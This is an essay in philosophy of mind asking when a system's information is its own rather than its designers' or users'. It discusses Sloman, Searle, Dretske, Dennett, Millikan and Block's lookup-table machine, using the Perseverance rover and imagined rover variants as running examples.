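# What a system needs in order to gather, interpret and use information of its own

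## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Philosophers of mind and action distinguish a system that gathers, interprets and uses information of its own from a thing that only stores information, passes it on, or moves as someone else directs. A filing cabinet holds a tax return, but a clerk has to read it. A remote-controlled toy car turns left because a child saw the table leg and pushed a stick. A dog catches the scent of a rabbit, takes it as worth following, and sets off along the hedge, all without anyone's help. A thermostat is harder to classify. It switches a boiler on when the room gets cold without anyone operating it, but somebody chose the temperature, and somebody else designed the metal strip inside it to bend as the room cools. People disagree about whether the thermostat itself decides anything.

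Aaron Sloman, in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), starts from the filing cabinet, which contains information but understands nothing. Sloman points out that copiers and card-sorters are active and understand nothing either, so activity alone is not enough for understanding. The question is what must be true of a system for the gathering, interpreting, deciding and acting to be done by the system itself, and by the whole system rather than one component. Sloman thinks that no clear boundary separates things that understand symbols from things that do not, which is one side of a long dispute about whether such requirements can be stated exactly.

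Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, and that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Someone who starts with a person signing a contract will find that a dog lacks most of what made the signing an action, and will have little to say about what the dog does have. The discussion includes thermostats and dogs for this reason.

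The question does not assume that the system is conscious or morally responsible. A dog can act on the smell of a rabbit without being morally to blame for what it does. One of Sloman's conditions for using symbols is that the user can examine, compare and change them, "though not necessarily consciously". He thinks the question of whether a machine that resembled people in every such respect would really feel pain is ultimately an ethical one about how to treat it. John Searle, by contrast, believed that only beings capable of conscious states could have states that are about anything, though he admitted that he did not know how to demonstrate this. If Searle was right, consciousness is one of the requirements, but that should be argued for rather than assumed in the question.

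### Four activities

The phrase "a system acts on information" covers four activities that can occur separately. For example, the Perseverance rover, which NASA landed on Mars in February 2021, does some of each activity itself, partly through an onboard self-driving program called AutoNav. Outside parties also do some of each for it.

A system *acquires* information when it enters a state that depends on conditions in its surroundings or within itself. The rover acquires information when its navigation cameras photograph the ground ahead. A camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars acquires other information for the rover, and planners on Earth work from its pictures.

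*Assessing* information means working out what it indicates and how far to trust it. With AutoNav, the Perseverance rover does this on board. *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023), an article from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover, includes an animation of AutoNav at work, in which coloured lines fan out from the front wheels to mark paths with potential hazards. Before two drives in December 2025, engineers did the assessing for the rover. They ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the vehicle and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

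*Deciding* means choosing one course of action when more than one is possible. AutoNav decides how to get round a boulder, while human "drivers" plan the larger route. For 28 years, over several missions, they have sketched a line of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent it to the rover to follow.

A system *uses* information when it behaves differently because of it, as the rover does when its wheels turn away from a rock that its cameras picked up. Scientists use the rover's information for their own purposes when they look at a picture and ask for a stop at an interesting boulder. Sloman remarks that a plant "uses" water in photosynthesis without having any explicit goal. A thermostat uses the bending of its strip in the same thin sense. Philosophers disagree, among other things, about whether a richer sense of use is necessary, in which the information serves the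 system's own purposes.

A single drive can combine decisions made by people and by the rover. In the summer of 2023 Perseverance crossed a dense boulder field, Snowdrift Peak. The straight-line route, including two stops for the scientists, was 520 metres, but the rover drove 759. Much of the extra distance came from its AutoNav software steering round rocks that the orbital images had not shown. People chose the destination, and the rover found a route that they could not have planned from those images. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres that the rover travelled in its first Martian year. That figure covers only driving, and it measures the ground that the software assessed. Planners on Earth still mapped out the general routes.

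### Designers, users and operators

An *outside party* is anyone who does part of this work from outside the system. Outside parties can have three roles, which differ in when they act. A *designer* acts before the system runs. Whatever the engineer who chose the metal for the thermostat's strip contributed to tonight's switching is already in the device. A *user* reads the results afterwards, like the clerk at the cabinet. An *operator* intervenes while the system runs, in response to current conditions, and the child with the toy car is the clearest example. One person can fill several roles. A householder who glances at the thermostat's dial is a user, and becomes an operator by turning it.

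Each role raises its own doubt. Where a user does all the interpreting, the signs in the system may have only derived meaning, the kind that words in a book have because somebody reads them. With an operator the worry is about deciding. A designer is the most awkward case, since every artefact has one and a designer with enough foresight could in principle have done the assessing and the deciding in advance. (Dogs have breeders and trainers, whom nobody credits with the smelling.)

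Distance makes it harder to tell an operator from a designer. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, and a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel that far, so nobody can steer a rover there with a joystick. Planners send a set of instructions, and the rover carries them out later, when nobody can correct it in time. The planners are better described as operators than as designers of a day-long program, because they base each new plan on the rover's latest data.

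An outside party can also be a program. For the drives of December 2025, the waypoints came from Anthropic's Claude, a vision-language model, which is a program that takes in images as well as text. The model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. With the waypoints in its memory, the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. The model did work that human planners normally do, but the rover still received its waypoints from elsewhere. If the vehicle, the model and the engineers were counted as one large system, none of them would be an outside party. Any claim about what "the system" does therefore needs a boundary first. For a rover, the natural boundary is the vehicle and everything that travels with it.

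### Information as pattern and information as content

The word "information" has two senses, and much confusion comes from switching between them. In the first, *syntactic* sense, information concerns the pattern of a signal and how likely that pattern was. Claude Shannon developed the mathematics for this sense in 1948. If a signal has probability *p*, its surprise value is −log₂ *p* bits. Suppose a camera unit sends "clear" seven times in eight and "blocked" one time in eight. Then "blocked" carries 3 bits and "clear" carries about 0.19. The average over many signals, which Shannon called the entropy, is about 0.54 bits per signal.

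That calculation does not depend on rocks. If the engineers swapped the two words, or if the camera broke and the unit kept sending the same signals at random in the same proportions, none of the figures would change. Shannon knew this, and Isaac (2018) quotes his remark that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", identifying it as the source of the received view that the theory cannot analyse content.

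*Semantic* information is what a signal conveys about something, such as that a rock blocks the way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, theories of semantic information investigate the information that messages carry and leave aside the signal's surprise value. A filing cabinet full of tax returns holds plenty of information in both the syntactic and semantic senses, but the content is there for the clerk, not the cabinet. Semantic information, unlike syntactic information, therefore raises the question of whom the content is for.

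Sloman uses propositional logic to show how little the pattern of a machine's operations determines what its symbols mean. A computer's manual may state that 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". But propositional logic is symmetrical, so if we exchange "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" throughout, all the formal operations work as before. The way the machine manipulates ones and zeros therefore gives no more reason to read 1 as "true" than as "false". On his account, the machine breaks the symmetry by using its stored statements. It may check them and discard those that fail, which connects "true" with surviving the checks. Or it may plan with them, in which case the true ones are generally those that let it achieve its goals. He grants that neither connection is simple, since a check can go wrong and a true belief combined with a false one can produce a disastrous plan.

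The same thought leads Sloman to a rough formula for when a symbol means something to the machine that contains it. A symbol *S* means to a system *U* that *P* is the case if, in certain contexts, *S* causes *U* to do certain things only if *P* is the case. A bit in the rover's memory would mean "rock ahead" to the rover because it makes the wheels turn only when there is a rock ahead. Read generously, the formula also covers the thermostat, whose bent strip starts the boiler only when the room is cold. Sloman would probably not object, because he offers the formula as one of a set of conditions, and different combinations of these define different concepts of understanding.

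### Control

That formula ties content to what a state makes a system do, so it requires the idea of *control*, which is the steering of a process by states that can select among different outcomes. The simplest way to achieve control is *feedback*, where the result of one action returns as input to the next. A thermostat, for example, in effect subtracts the temperature of the room from the temperature on the dial. If the difference rises above, say, half a degree, the thermostat turns the boiler on. The boiler warms the room, the difference shrinks, and the thermostat turns the boiler off once the room is half a degree too warm.

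Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) made this loop the basis of a general science of control in animals and machines. *Control Information Theory*, a later paper on Wiener's programme, lists examples of feedback in the growth of embryos, the activity of single cells and plants. Such breadth is a reason to be cautious about treating feedback as enough for a system to have and use information of its own, since many things would then qualify that few people would describe that way.

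A second way to control a process is to choose among represented options. The system describes several things it might do, compares them by some standard, and acts on the best one. The lines that fan out from Perseverance's wheels illustrate such a set of descriptions, each for a path the rover has not taken and may never take. A thermostat has two possible outputs but no description of either. Sloman's conditions include this capacity to represent hypothetical possibilities for planning or prediction. He adds a condition about the standard of comparison, which is that for information to matter to a machine, the machine would need its own preferences and mechanisms that create and modify its goals.

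Control also comes in levels. Sloman (1994), in *Semantics in an intelligent control system*, describes a mind as a self-modifying control system with a hierarchy of control levels. The thermostat has one level, and the householder who turns the dial supplies the next. Having several levels in one animal creates a difficulty, because a process inside the animal can be controlled without the animal itself controlling it. For example, the muscles that narrow a dog's pupils in bright light work by feedback, but we would hardly say that the dog narrowed them. Philosophers reserve the word *guidance* for control by the individual as a whole.

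### One rover in four versions

Four versions of an imaginary Mars rover allow these factors to vary one at a time. Each has wheels, a camera, a heater and a radio, and each is 60 metres short of an outcrop that it is to photograph. It is late afternoon, the temperature is falling, and a rock that no orbital image showed is in the way. On an easy day, all four might leave identical tracks in the sand. The example must allow for this because, as Sloman says, how a system produces its behaviour is relevant, and one run of good behaviour may have very different sources.

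**A remotely operated rover** sends its camera picture to Earth. People there see the rock, read off the temperature and send back a command to turn left twenty degrees, drive two metres and switch the heater on. The rover carries out the command, sends another picture and waits. At the average distance of Mars, signal travel alone takes about twenty-five minutes for each exchange. In 1973 the Soviet Union ran a vehicle much like this, Lunokhod 2, on the Moon, where the delay is short enough for real-time driving. Five controllers on Earth steered it using television frames that each took between three and twenty-one seconds to arrive.

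**The lookup-table rover.** Nobody on Earth intervenes. The rover carries a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible combination of sensor readings with a command. Its engineers filled in the table before launch. This afternoon's readings match one entry, which contains the command that the people on Earth would have sent: turn left twenty degrees, drive two metres and switch on the heater. No real table could be that large, so this version is a thought experiment.

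The **divided rover** has three controllers on one chassis. The first drives the wheels and steers away when its own bumper touches something. The second runs the heater using its own thermometer. The third points the camera at whatever is brightest. The controllers exchange no signals, and each has its own battery, so not even a voltage drop can carry information between them. Even if the camera has a perfect view of a rock ahead, the rover steers away only after the bumper hits it.

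In the **integrated rover**, the same three controllers share a battery and a common store of information. The camera adds its view of the rock to a map that the wheel controller uses. Heating and driving draw on the same charge, so a program compares three options: going round the rock now, taking a longer and flatter route, or stopping until morning. It works out how much charge each would use and weighs the value of photographing the outcrop against the risk of freezing overnight. If the wheel counter registers ten metres but the camera images show six, the program detects the conflict, rejects the wheel count because wheels spin in loose sand, and corrects the map before comparing the options again. The rover's engineers wrote the rule for comparing options and set its weights before launch.

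## Whose information it is: the system's, its users' or its designers'

The map inside the integrated rover has a mark where the camera detected a rock. An engineer on Earth can read that mark, and the wheel controller uses it to steer. Philosophers disagree about whether such a mark could mean "rock" to the rover or only to the engineer. John Searle gave the best-known argument that it means something only to the engineer.

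### Searle's argument

An encyclopedia is a plain case of derived meaning. Suppose somebody loads the whole text into a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user may think that the machine knows a lot about Belgium, but people wrote the entries, people ask the questions, and only people understand the answers. Searle thinks that every computer is in this position, however clever its program. Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*, so they often put his claim by saying that people have intrinsic intentionality and computers have only the derived kind. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, counts this among the most influential arguments against the claim that computers can think. It has five steps:

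1. A computer handles symbols by their shape alone, following formal rules.
2. Neither the shape of a symbol nor the rules for handling it settle what the symbol means.
3. So if a computer's symbols mean anything, their meaning comes from the people who program the computer or read its output.
4. A person's thoughts do not get their meaning from anyone else's interpretation.
5. So a computer's symbols have only derived meaning, and people's thoughts do not.

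In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle quotes a slogan for the view he opposes, "the mind is to the brain as the program is to the hardware". The first two steps do count against that slogan. A program is a set of formal rules, which don't determine meaning, as Sloman's exchange of "true" and "false" shows. Searle himself supports the second step with the Chinese room, his story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules but understands none of it.

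*Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes on the debate from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, reports that Searle later made the stronger claim that even the symbols are not in the physics. A voltage in a chip counts as a 1 only because an observer treats it as a 1, so its being a 1 has no causal power of its own. That may be true of the label, but the voltage turns the rover's wheels whatever anyone calls it, which points to a gap in step 3. Even if rules and shapes do not fix what a symbol means, it does not follow that people must. The symbol's causal connections, both to what produces it in the world and to what it makes the machine do, might fix its meaning instead. A rover has such connections through its camera and wheels. Fred Dretske and Aaron Sloman both looked for meaning in causal connections, though they disagree about which ones matter.

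### Dretske and the animal that learns

Dretske, an American philosopher, agreed with Searle that handling symbols by rule is not enough, and asked what a builder would have to add. He argued that just as a recipe for candy cannot list candy as an ingredient, an explanation of the mind cannot include anyone's interpretations, because interpreting is already thinking. His own basic ingredient was underived meaning. The Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi notes give his example of a compass, which anyone can buy at a hardware store and whose needle points north whether or not anybody looks at it.

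However, a compass does very little with its meaning. In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), Dretske complained that what a computer's symbols mean to us makes no difference to what the computer does. He later illustrated this kind of irrelevance with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass, which would have broken whatever her words meant. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he concludes that symbols are information, in the true sense, only if they have some relevance for the entity that manipulates them.

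It is not obvious how a symbol's meaning could have effects. Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* reads the 1985 paper as separating people from animals and machines on the grounds that only people respond to a symbol's meaning as well as to the symbol itself. Beckermann objects that merely having a meaning is not one of a symbol's causal properties, even in people. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed a way for meaning to have some causal influence, which applies to any animal that learns.

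Dretske starts with *indication*. A state C indicates a condition F if, in the circumstances, C would not occur unless F were the case. A ringing doorbell normally indicates that someone is pressing the button. If a short circuit makes it ring, the ring does not indicate that someone is pressing the button, so indication cannot be false. When C has the function of indicating F, Dretske says that C *represents* F. For C to be wrong about F, it must have this function and fail to perform it. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, quotes his reason for insisting on the possibility of error: only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has, when it gets things right, "something approximating meaning".

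Dretske separates two kinds of cause to explain where such functions come from. His example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the *triggering* cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and the programming are the *structuring* causes, which explain why moving the mouse shifts the cursor rather than dimming the screen. In a thermostat, a drop in temperature triggers the heater by bending a metal strip. The bend turns on the heater because an engineer connected the two, knowing that the strip bends when the room is cold. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain why the bend turns on the heater, but only through what the engineer knew.

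A rat in a Skinner box can press a bar to get food, in this case only while a light is on. Some state C in the rat's visual system occurs when the light is on. At first C has no effect on pressing. The rat sometimes presses by accident, and when presses that follow C bring food, the connection from C to pressing grows stronger. If C occurs exactly when the light is on, every press that C prompts brings food. If C occurred at random and the light were on half the time, only half of those presses would bring food, the same as at any other moment, so the rat would not learn to press after C in particular. C therefore comes to control the pressing *because* it indicates the light. On Dretske's account, C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light. It can then also misrepresent, as when a reflection off somebody's watch produces C while the light is off and the trained rat presses without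 getting food.

The contrast is easiest to see if we take the indication away. Suppose that a supplier misinformed the engineer, and the strip in fact bends at random. The engineer connects it to the heater all the same. But if C had been random, the rat would not have learned to press when C occurred. The thermostat's wiring depends on what somebody believed about the strip, whereas the rat's depends on what C really did indicate. (An experimenter arranged the box, of course. But a dog can learn to follow the scent of rabbits in a field that nobody arranged.)

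An artefact can still qualify on this account. Dretske wrote to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that he thought it logically possible to create an artefact that *acquired* underived meaning, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. Anything the engineers foresaw and provided for, however brilliantly, would give the machine's states only assigned functions.

Jerry Fodor, who also wanted a theory of error, objected that Dretske's theory needs training to end at a definite point. C cannot misrepresent anything while it is still acquiring its function, but it can afterwards, and nothing marks where the training ends. That may show only that the ability to misrepresent comes by degrees. Innate behaviour is a harder case for Dretske. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has learned anything, so on his account the pushing does not result from beliefs or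 desires. He accepted this and said he did not think there were any innate beliefs. But if trial and error within one lifetime can give a state its function, it is hard to see why trial and error over the history of a species could not do the same.

Dretske's account also has a problem with timing. C has the function of indicating the light only once it controls the pressing, so that function cannot explain how C came to control it. What explains this is the correlation between C and the light, which existed before C represented anything. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails to yield representation, although the way it fails suggests a better theory. The timing problem is serious for Dretske's project, which was to show that content as such explains behaviour. It is less serious for the contrast between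 the rat and the thermostat, because even if only the correlation was a cause, it shaped the rat's behaviour without depending on anyone's beliefs about it.

### Sloman's conditions for using symbols

For Dretske, whose information something is depends on history, whereas Sloman asks what a system can do with its symbols now. He starts with the problem of how a person or a machine can take one thing to refer to another, which he calls the semantic linkage problem. Programs that answer questions about stories often translate the sentences into an internal notation. A machine that does not understand that notation does little more than store the sentences, as a filing cabinet would. If understanding the notation always required another translation, the translating would never end, so some symbols must mean something to the machine without translation.

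Sloman finds the simplest case inside an ordinary computer. Every location in its memory has a number, called an address. When an instruction contains an address, the address makes the computer read or change the contents of that location. The address refers to the location *for the computer* in the sense that it makes the computer's activities involve that location. A list of the same addresses on an engineer's desk does not affect what the computer does.

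Reference to things outside the machine is a harder case, because a system can refer to what it has never sensed. Sloman imagines two programs. One has television cameras and mechanical arms. The other is the same but lacks the parts that run them, and has only a screen and keyboard through which others can tell it things. He thinks the second can still think about the same world, as can a blind and paralysed person who talks and listens. Its symbols get most of their meaning from their connections with one another, much as someone blind from birth can understand a good deal about colour words from their links with "surface" or "stripe". But it needs some causal link to the world, even an indirect one through other speakers. Without one, a thinker could think only about some possible world of a certain kind, and never about a particular thing such as the Tower of London.

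The other main conditions concern what the user does with the symbols. Take the example of a warehouse robot with records of what is on each shelf. Sloman requires that it be able to examine the world and tell true statements from false ones, for example by looking at shelf 12, seeing kettles and striking out "lamps". It should correct its own errors. If two records place one crate in different aisles, it should notice the conflict and find out which record to reject. It should also draw inferences, for example that a crate of lamps is fragile because lamps are. And it may use symbols to formulate goals, such as having the crate by the door at noon. The robot can do all this without anyone reading its records. Sloman concludes that even simple computers, which meet several of his conditions, attach a primitive sort of meaning to their symbols, independently of how people interpret them.

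Searle could reply that the robot is still only handling symbols, though more of them and in more ways. Sloman challenges the critic to describe precisely what is missing. The challenge is reasonable, since "real meaning" is not a description. But failing to meet it is not the same as agreeing that the robot understands, and Sloman's case rests on an accumulation of similarities, none of them decisive.

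Sloman (1994) distinguishes between manipulating information and using it. A copier manipulates the information in a letter, and the person who reads the copy uses it. One of his examples of a machine that uses information is an operating system, the program that shares a computer's memory and processor time among other programs. It gathers data that only it uses. A record of how long each program has been waiting may exist for a fraction of a second, affect which program runs next, and vanish without anyone seeing it. The people at the keyboard benefit from this record, but it would be odd to insist that it is information only for people, since they do not read it.

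Yet the operating system has nothing at stake in which program runs next. Sloman had already argued in 1985 that storing information, deriving consequences and executing instructions leave out a major part of human understanding, which is that what we understand *matters* to us. For anything to matter to a machine, it would need preferences, and these require mechanisms that generate motives and compare them when they conflict. Full flexibility would also require mechanisms that produce new generators and comparators. If a machine's desires had grown out of years of experience, it would be much less plausible to call them only its programmer's. A machine without all this might understand enough to be a slavish servant, but Sloman would not entrust it with running a company or minding children.

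Sloman holds that a symbol can mean something to a machine that has no motives but cannot matter to it. When Dretske demands that symbols have relevance for whatever manipulates them, he could be asking that they mean something to it or that they matter to it. In the rat's case, C does both, since it controls the pressing and the rat is hungry. Food would be a poor reward for a rat that did not want it, which suggests that learning of Dretske's kind depends on something like a motive from the start.

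### Design by engineers and design by natural selection

A defender of Searle can accept everything said about links, tests and goals and still argue that the meanings must ultimately belong to the engineers, because they put all of these into the system. In a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett asked what this objection implies about people.

Dennett imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie in a hibernation capsule until 2401. You cannot rely on your descendants to look after the capsule, so you build a giant robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger. Because you will be unconscious, the robot must make its own plans. Other people's robots may compete for the same fuel, so it must also judge when an alliance is worth the risk. It may take up projects that last a century, and another robot may even persuade it to adopt one that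 defeats your purpose. If design by someone else makes meaning derived, then everything in this robot has only derived meaning, however well it plans. But natural selection designed us. Dennett borrows Richard Dawkins's picture of organisms as survival machines for their genes, which puts us in the robot's position and the genes in the sleeper's. He concludes that our meaning is also derived, and that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

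Anyone who finds this incredible can reject the idea that design makes meaning derived, or can look for a relevant difference between an engineer and natural selection. Nanay does the second. He argues that calling a computer's meaning derived implies that the programmer's design is *enough* to explain what the computer's states have the function of doing, not just that it contributes to the explanation. Avoiding a coffee spill helps to explain why his shirt is white, but nobody would call its whiteness derived. Some philosophers of biology, following Elliott Sober, doubt that selection contributes even that much. They argue that selection only eliminates organisms, while mutation and inheritance explain the traits of those that remain. Karen Neander replies that selection accumulated over many generations does help to explain those traits. Nanay's main objection holds even if she is right,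 because helping to explain a trait is not the same as being enough to explain it.

Nanay's argument concerns how a function passes from one thing to another. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because its maker designed that object, or that model, to open them. Selection, however, acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, so before we can extend the function to the person's own heart, we must show that it is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to do so and rejects them all. Classing hearts by their function is circular, since the function is what we wanted to explain. Classing them by shape fails because fish and crocodile hearts differ and a malformed heart is still a heart. Classing them by common descent is too broad, since an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian share an origin but are different types of thing. So selection does not explain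 our intentionality in the way that a programmer explains a computer's.

If this reply works, it also blocks the ordinary biological explanation that hearts are for pumping because selection favoured hearts that pumped. The reply also helps Searle less than it first seems to. Nanay says outright that he has not shown that computers cannot think. His test is whether the programmer's design is enough to explain what a machine's states are for, and it may not be enough for a machine that has learned much of what it does.

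A simpler difference between encyclopedias and brains is that only encyclopedias have readers. Our genes do not interpret our thoughts, and neither does natural selection, which, as Dennett himself stresses, has no foresight and represents nothing. If derived meaning is meaning that something has only because someone else interprets it, then our thoughts do not have derived meaning, whatever designed us. But the robot of 2401 does not have derived meaning either, since its owner is asleep and cannot interpret its states. Dennett's comparison between the robot and ourselves therefore holds up well, but it supports the opposite conclusion, that being designed does not make meaning derived in either case, at least as well as it supports his own.

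If no outside party interprets a signal, something else must determine what it means. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* appeared in 1984, looks to the signal's *consumer*, the part of the system that uses it. Certain bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In northern waters this leads them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Their swimming mechanism has kept them alive only when the magnets' direction led to water low in oxygen, so for Millikan the signal means that such water lies in that direction. If somebody holds a bar magnet over the dish and the bacteria swim to their deaths, the signal is false. If the magnets indicated only the direction of the local field, as a more cautious observer might say, they would not be wrong even then. On Millikan's account, the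 content does not depend on a biologist's interpretation, because the mechanism that relies on the signal being correct is part of the bacterium.

Machines have consumers too: when the coin tester in a drinks machine accepts a coin, the part that releases the can uses the tester's signal. But on Millikan's view, an artefact normally gets its functions from people's intentions, and Dennett's example shows how a change in those intentions can change what a machine's state means. Such a tester can't distinguish Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters, because American mints struck both from the same stock. If an American machine is shipped to Panama and its new owner chooses it to accept quarter-balboas, the state that used to mean "US quarter" comes to mean "quarter-balboa", and American quarters now count as slugs, even though nothing inside the machine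 has changed.

Dennett holds that human thoughts are open to the same kind of reinterpretation, and that where two accounts of a state's function fit equally well, there is no further fact about what it means. Theories that get meaning from causes face this difficulty in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a symbol that both dogs and blows to the head can cause. Such a theory has to explain why the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head". Millikan's account rules out many such readings by looking at what the signal's consumer needs. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake, because its stomach needs food. But this does not obviously decide between "fly" and "food", since the two have usually gone together in the frog's pond. The signal's meaning can be somewhat indefinite and still be the frog's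 own, however, because the frog uses the signal on either reading.

### The lookup-table rover and the integrated rover

Nobody on Earth reads the lookup-table rover's sensors while it operates. The readings make its wheels turn, so they have a consumer on board, and in Sloman's thinnest sense they mean something to the rover. But an engineer did most of the interpreting before launch, by judging that a certain combination of readings meant a rock ahead and a cold evening, and writing a command beside it. If the engineer had been wrong and the readings came from a shadow, the table would contain the same command. By Dretske's standard, the rover is therefore in the thermostat's position, with many more settings. It does no better at correcting errors. If its wheel counter and camera disagree, the table may hold a good command for that disagreement, but only because the engineer noticed that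 both could not be right.

The integrated rover's program detects when the wheel count and the camera images give conflicting estimates of the same distance. It corrects its map and uses the map both to steer and to choose a route. On Sloman's view, the map means something to the rover because this process meets his conditions of truth-testing, error correction and inference in a simple form, without anyone outside having to know that it happened.

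Dretske would ask how the map came to steer the wheels. The engineers connected them and wrote the rule for giving the wheel count less weight in loose sand, so these connections, like the thermostat's, were made by designers. Suppose instead that the rover had started by giving both instruments equal weight, and had learned to give the wheel count less weight on rippled ground after forty drives in which the count ran high there. The look of the ripples would then control the correction because ripples indicated slipping wheels, and Dretske could grant that this one state means something to the rover, even if everything else on board has only assigned functions.

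If that rover's memory is copied into a new rover of the same model, the two will behave identically on the next patch of ripples. But the copy has never slipped on anything, so on Dretske's account its states lack the history that gave the original's states their functions. Sloman would see no difference between them. He seems to be right about who is doing the assessing now, because the copy detects and corrects its errors exactly as the original does. The learning history is relevant to whether the competence came from the engineers or from driving on the terrain.

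Neither rover's information matters to it in Sloman's sense. Engineers chose the weights even in the integrated rover, which cannot create or revise goals. If its battery fails in the night, the plan has failed by the standard the rover itself applied, but that failure will matter to the people who chose the standard, not to the rover.

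## Systems run by remote operators or by stored answers

People choose the remotely operated rover's commands while it waits in the sand, and they chose the lookup-table rover's commands before launch. It seems natural to say that neither rover decides anything, but it is harder to say why. Perhaps a decision has to happen inside the thing that acts on it, or at the time of the action. Or perhaps place and time don't matter, and the rovers decide nothing because somebody else makes the decisions. Philosophers have invented several cases in which some of these explanations apply and others don't.

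### Block's machine

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether a machine can think with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. But judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), therefore removes the judge and states the idea behind the test in a stronger form. On this view, intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he argues, no intelligence.

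The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and typing speed is limited. In Block's thought experiment, a team of programmers goes through all these conversations and keeps those in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imitate a definite person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha on an afternoon when her nephew has sat her down at a teletype. They record the results on tape for a machine to search. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. After the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

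The machine checks the whole conversation so far against its list, not just the last remark. Suppose the judge mentions early on that her dog has died, and half an hour later asks Aunt Bertha, "Why might I be feeling low?" The reply can mention the dog, because the programmer who wrote it would have read the earlier remark. A long enough list can imitate memory and even learning this way.

Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. He imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. A grid of ten by ten dots allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 10³⁰, and about 10³⁰¹ possible sequences of ten pictures. Those numbers are huge but finite, so programmers could in principle list a movement for every sequence. The resulting robot would do in every situation what a thinking creature would do.

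Block concludes that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, two systems can behave identically in every actual and possible situation while only one of them thinks. Whether behaviour is intelligent would then depend partly on how it is produced, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The doctrine rules out only some ways of producing the behaviour, such as looking up the answer, so Martians who reasoned by quite different methods from ours could still be intelligent.

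We already judge people this way. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are in effect playing each other. Jones read about this method in a comic book, and once we know he is using it, we stop giving him credit for the moves.

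One objection is that the machine could not exist. Block takes an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of a hundred such sentences then allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, which a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute. I think this is a fair reply to a definition, but behaviour is still strong evidence of intelligence in practice, because no real machine could store enough answers for an hour's conversation.

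Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system must also avoid searches that grow explosively with the length of the task. Block points out that Dennett thereby concedes the main point, because the amended definition also makes intelligence depend on what happens between the question and the answer.

### What the table leaves out

The obvious explanation for the machine's stupidity is that somebody else did the thinking. If it types a good pun, the programmers may remember that their colleague Jones thought of it. Sloman described a similar device, a huge lookup table written by a programmer with extraordinary foresight, who anticipated every question, worked out the answers and stored them in the table.

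Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which also emits sensible replies that someone else thought up. The person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, but the programmers never see what the judge types. Block says that the machine, not the programmers, would therefore be responding even if they kept adding tape during the conversation. So a system can respond to a question without working out the response, as Block's machine does.

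However, borrowed thinking cannot be the whole explanation, as Block shows in a footnote. Suppose that a cosmic accident produced the same machine, with the same tape, and no programmer ever existed. The machine would have nobody's intelligence to echo, yet it would be just as unintelligent as before. Block concludes that it is unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary sort. The programmers' work explains only why such a simple process gives such good answers. This also limits the objection that whatever a machine does is really its designer's doing. Block thinks that if people built a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, much as a child's is, however hard the parents worked to develop it.

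He admits that he cannot say what the missing "richness" consists of. This gap becomes more worrying with another of his examples, a computer that predicts your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He suspects that it would not be thinking either, though it does an immense amount of work. He calls his case for this incomplete, and the conclusion is much less secure than the one about the tape.

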